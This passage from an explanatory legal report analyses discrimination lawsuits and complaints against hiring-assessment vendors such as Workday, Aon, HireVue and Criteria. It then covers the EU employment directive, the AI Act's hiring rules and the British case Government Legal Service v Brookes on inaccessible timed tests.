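On June 22, 2026, Lin allowed this claim to proceed. Workday had argued that the plaintiff, Jill Hughes, did not have permission to add the new allegations (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). Lin decided that Hughes did have permission, but she did not decide whether Workday's software uses such proxies.

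Lin also let applicants outside California continue their claims under the state's law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. She dismissed a new race claim and struck another theory because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add either.

Workday denies the allegations. In a statement quoted by The American Bazaar (2026), it said that its technology uses only job qualifications, not characteristics such as disability, and that its tools do not make hiring decisions. The first point does not fully rebut the claim that the software used proxies for such characteristics, but the plaintiffs still have to prove that it did.

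The largest group the court has approved so far is defined by age. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* reports that the court let Mobley represent applicants aged 40 or older who choose to join, while his request to represent a wider class was still pending. Disability claims may be harder to combine, because applicants may have lost marks for different reasons.

#### Aon

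In May 2024, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Aon, a large seller of hiring tests. The ACLU's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) alleges that Aon made false and deceptive marketing claims about products that discriminate on the basis of disability, race or both. The products are a personality questionnaire, a video interview tool and a cognitive test called gridChallenge.

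The complaint offers different evidence for race and disability. For race, Legal Dive reports, it cites Aon's own research showing lower average cognitive scores for several ethnic groups than for white test-takers. For disability, it argues that the questionnaire measures traits that overlap with the diagnostic criteria for autism and mental health conditions. This overlap is a reason to investigate, but it does not show how autistic applicants score.

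Aon replied that its assessments follow legal and professional guidelines and that employers use them alongside other methods. Those other methods would not help an applicant whom the employer rejects based on the assessment alone.

Dustin Jones, a biracial man with autism and other diagnoses, sued Aon and the outsourcing company MarketStar in December 2025. He had filed a charge two years earlier with the EEOC, which dismissed it and gave him notice of his right to sue. His *Class Action Complaint* (2025) alleges that MarketStar automatically rejects or gives low priority to people who score low on Aon's tests.

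The complaint alleges that Aon's documents show score gaps that disadvantage people with mental health disabilities, and that Aon never studied whether the tests harm applicants with autism, depression or several other conditions. Both allegations can be true only if the first is inferred from personality traits. Jones's lawyers will probably need direct evidence of how people with these conditions score, or of how the test affected him.

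#### Intuit and HireVue

In March 2025, the ACLU and other groups filed a complaint against the financial software company Intuit and the interview company HireVue. Public Justice's *Complaint Filed Against Intuit and HireVue Over Biased AI Hiring Technology* (2025) describes the applicant, D.K., as a Deaf Indigenous woman who had worked for Intuit in seasonal roles since 2019 and received good feedback. Her supervisor encouraged her to apply for a promotion, which required a HireVue video interview.

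D.K. allegedly asked for human-generated captions so that she could follow the instructions and questions, and Intuit refused. After rejecting her, the company advised her to "practice active listening". The complaint also alleges that HireVue's speech recognition works worse for deaf speakers and non-white speakers.

Both companies said the complaint had no merit. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, said Intuit had not used an AI-based assessment in the interview, and Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all applicants. If Friedman is right, the argument about biased scoring is much weaker. The alleged refusal of captions would still matter, because the duty to accommodate applies whether software or a person scores the interview.

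#### Criteria

On October 6, 2026, the ACLU asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria, the company behind the Criteria Cognitive Aptitude Test. The complaint focuses on another Criteria product, Emotify, which is meant to measure emotional intelligence by having applicants interpret facial expressions.

The ACLU (2026) argues that Emotify closely resembles clinical tests for autism. If so, using it before a job offer could violate the bans on medical inquiries in both California law and the ADA. This argument depends on whether the test is likely to reveal information about a disability, not on whether it predicts job performance, and it does not require statistics on how many autistic applicants fail.

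The resemblance alone does not settle the case. Under the EEOC's guidance, some questions related to mental health are not medical inquiries, such as whether friends would describe someone as generally optimistic. Criteria could argue that recognising emotions is a useful social skill and that a low score has many causes. The ACLU's announcement does not include a response from the company.

The complaint also raises concerns about Criteria's cognitive aptitude test, but it is unclear from the announcement whether those concerns involve the test's time limit. A direct challenge to such a limit would be more relevant to completion time than any of the other disputes.

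### European and British law

In the European Union, Directive 2000/78 bans disability discrimination in employment, including in selection criteria. Its rule on indirect discrimination covers apparently neutral practices that would put people with a particular disability at a disadvantage. An employer can justify such a practice if it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The directive also requires reasonable accommodation unless this would impose a disproportionate burden.

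The words "would put" help small groups because an applicant can show a likely disadvantage without waiting for enough people to fail the test. The directive lets countries allow statistical evidence but does not require it. A blind applicant might instead rely on an expert to show that a screen-reader user cannot answer the questions in the time allowed.

In *Tartu Vangla* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a prison officer in Estonia who was dismissed because his hearing fell below a legal minimum. The court accepted that prison officers need to hear well enough to keep people safe, but ruled against an absolute threshold that left no opportunity to check whether he could do the job with reasonable accommodation. A test that rejects everyone who exceeds a fixed completion time has a similar weakness, although the court has not ruled on such a test.

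Applicants may still struggle to find out why they were rejected. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right under EU discrimination law to learn whether the employer had hired somebody else or on what criteria. But a court deciding whether to presume discrimination can consider the employer's refusal to provide any information.

#### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Their developers will have to manage risks, examine training data for bias, design for human oversight and meet accessibility requirements. Employers will have to follow the developers' instructions and assign trained people to oversee the systems.

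These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems such as hiring tools, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). In the meantime, the directive on employment discrimination applies, as does the AI Act's ban on using AI to infer emotions from people's faces or voices at work. The ban has been in force since February 2025, and the European Commission interprets it as covering recruitment.

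The AI Act generally excludes software that follows only rules written by people, so it may not cover a test with a 30-minute limit and a fixed pass mark. Discrimination law does not distinguish between such software and AI, because the disadvantage to the applicant is the same.

#### Government Legal Service v Brookes

The closest British case is *Government Legal Service v Brookes* (2017). Terri Brookes, who has Asperger's syndrome, applied to train as a government lawyer. The first stage was an online multiple-choice situational judgement test. She asked to give short written answers instead, because she found it hard to choose between fixed responses to imaginary situations. The service told her it had no alternative format. She scored 12, and the pass mark was 14.

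The service argued that it needed to test candidates' ability to make decisions. The employment tribunal accepted this as a legitimate aim but found that the service could have achieved it in a less discriminatory way by letting Brookes write her answers. The service had therefore discriminated against her indirectly and failed to make a reasonable adjustment. It had also treated her unfavourably because of something arising from her disability.

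On appeal, the service pointed out that the medical evidence did not clearly show why Brookes had failed, but the Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld the decision. Brookes was a capable candidate who had narrowly missed the pass mark, and people with Asperger's syndrome often find hypothetical questions difficult. The original tribunal was entitled to conclude that the format had probably put her at a disadvantage, especially as nobody had offered a better explanation.

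This is encouraging for applicants who fail an inaccessible timed test, because they rarely have perfect evidence of what caused a low score. But Brookes had told the service what she needed before taking the test, and a British employer generally has to make an adjustment only if it knows, or could reasonably have known, about the applicant's disability and the disadvantage. An applicant who says nothing may still claim indirect discrimination, which doesn't require the employer to have had that knowledge.

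The case also shows that extra time is not always the right adjustment, because another hour would not have made the fixed choices any easier for Brookes.

British law makes it easier than American law to check for such problems across all applicants. The Equality Act 2010 generally bans employers from asking about health before a job offer, but lets them ask in order to monitor diversity or to find out whether someone needs an adjustment to an assessment. An employer could therefore ask everyone who takes a test whether they used assistive technology, if it kept the answers out of the hiring decision and followed data protection law.

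The tribunal awarded Brookes £860 and recommended that the service apologise and review its procedures. Most applicants would not find that amount worth a long legal dispute, but a decision that leads an employer to change its test can help everyone who applies later.
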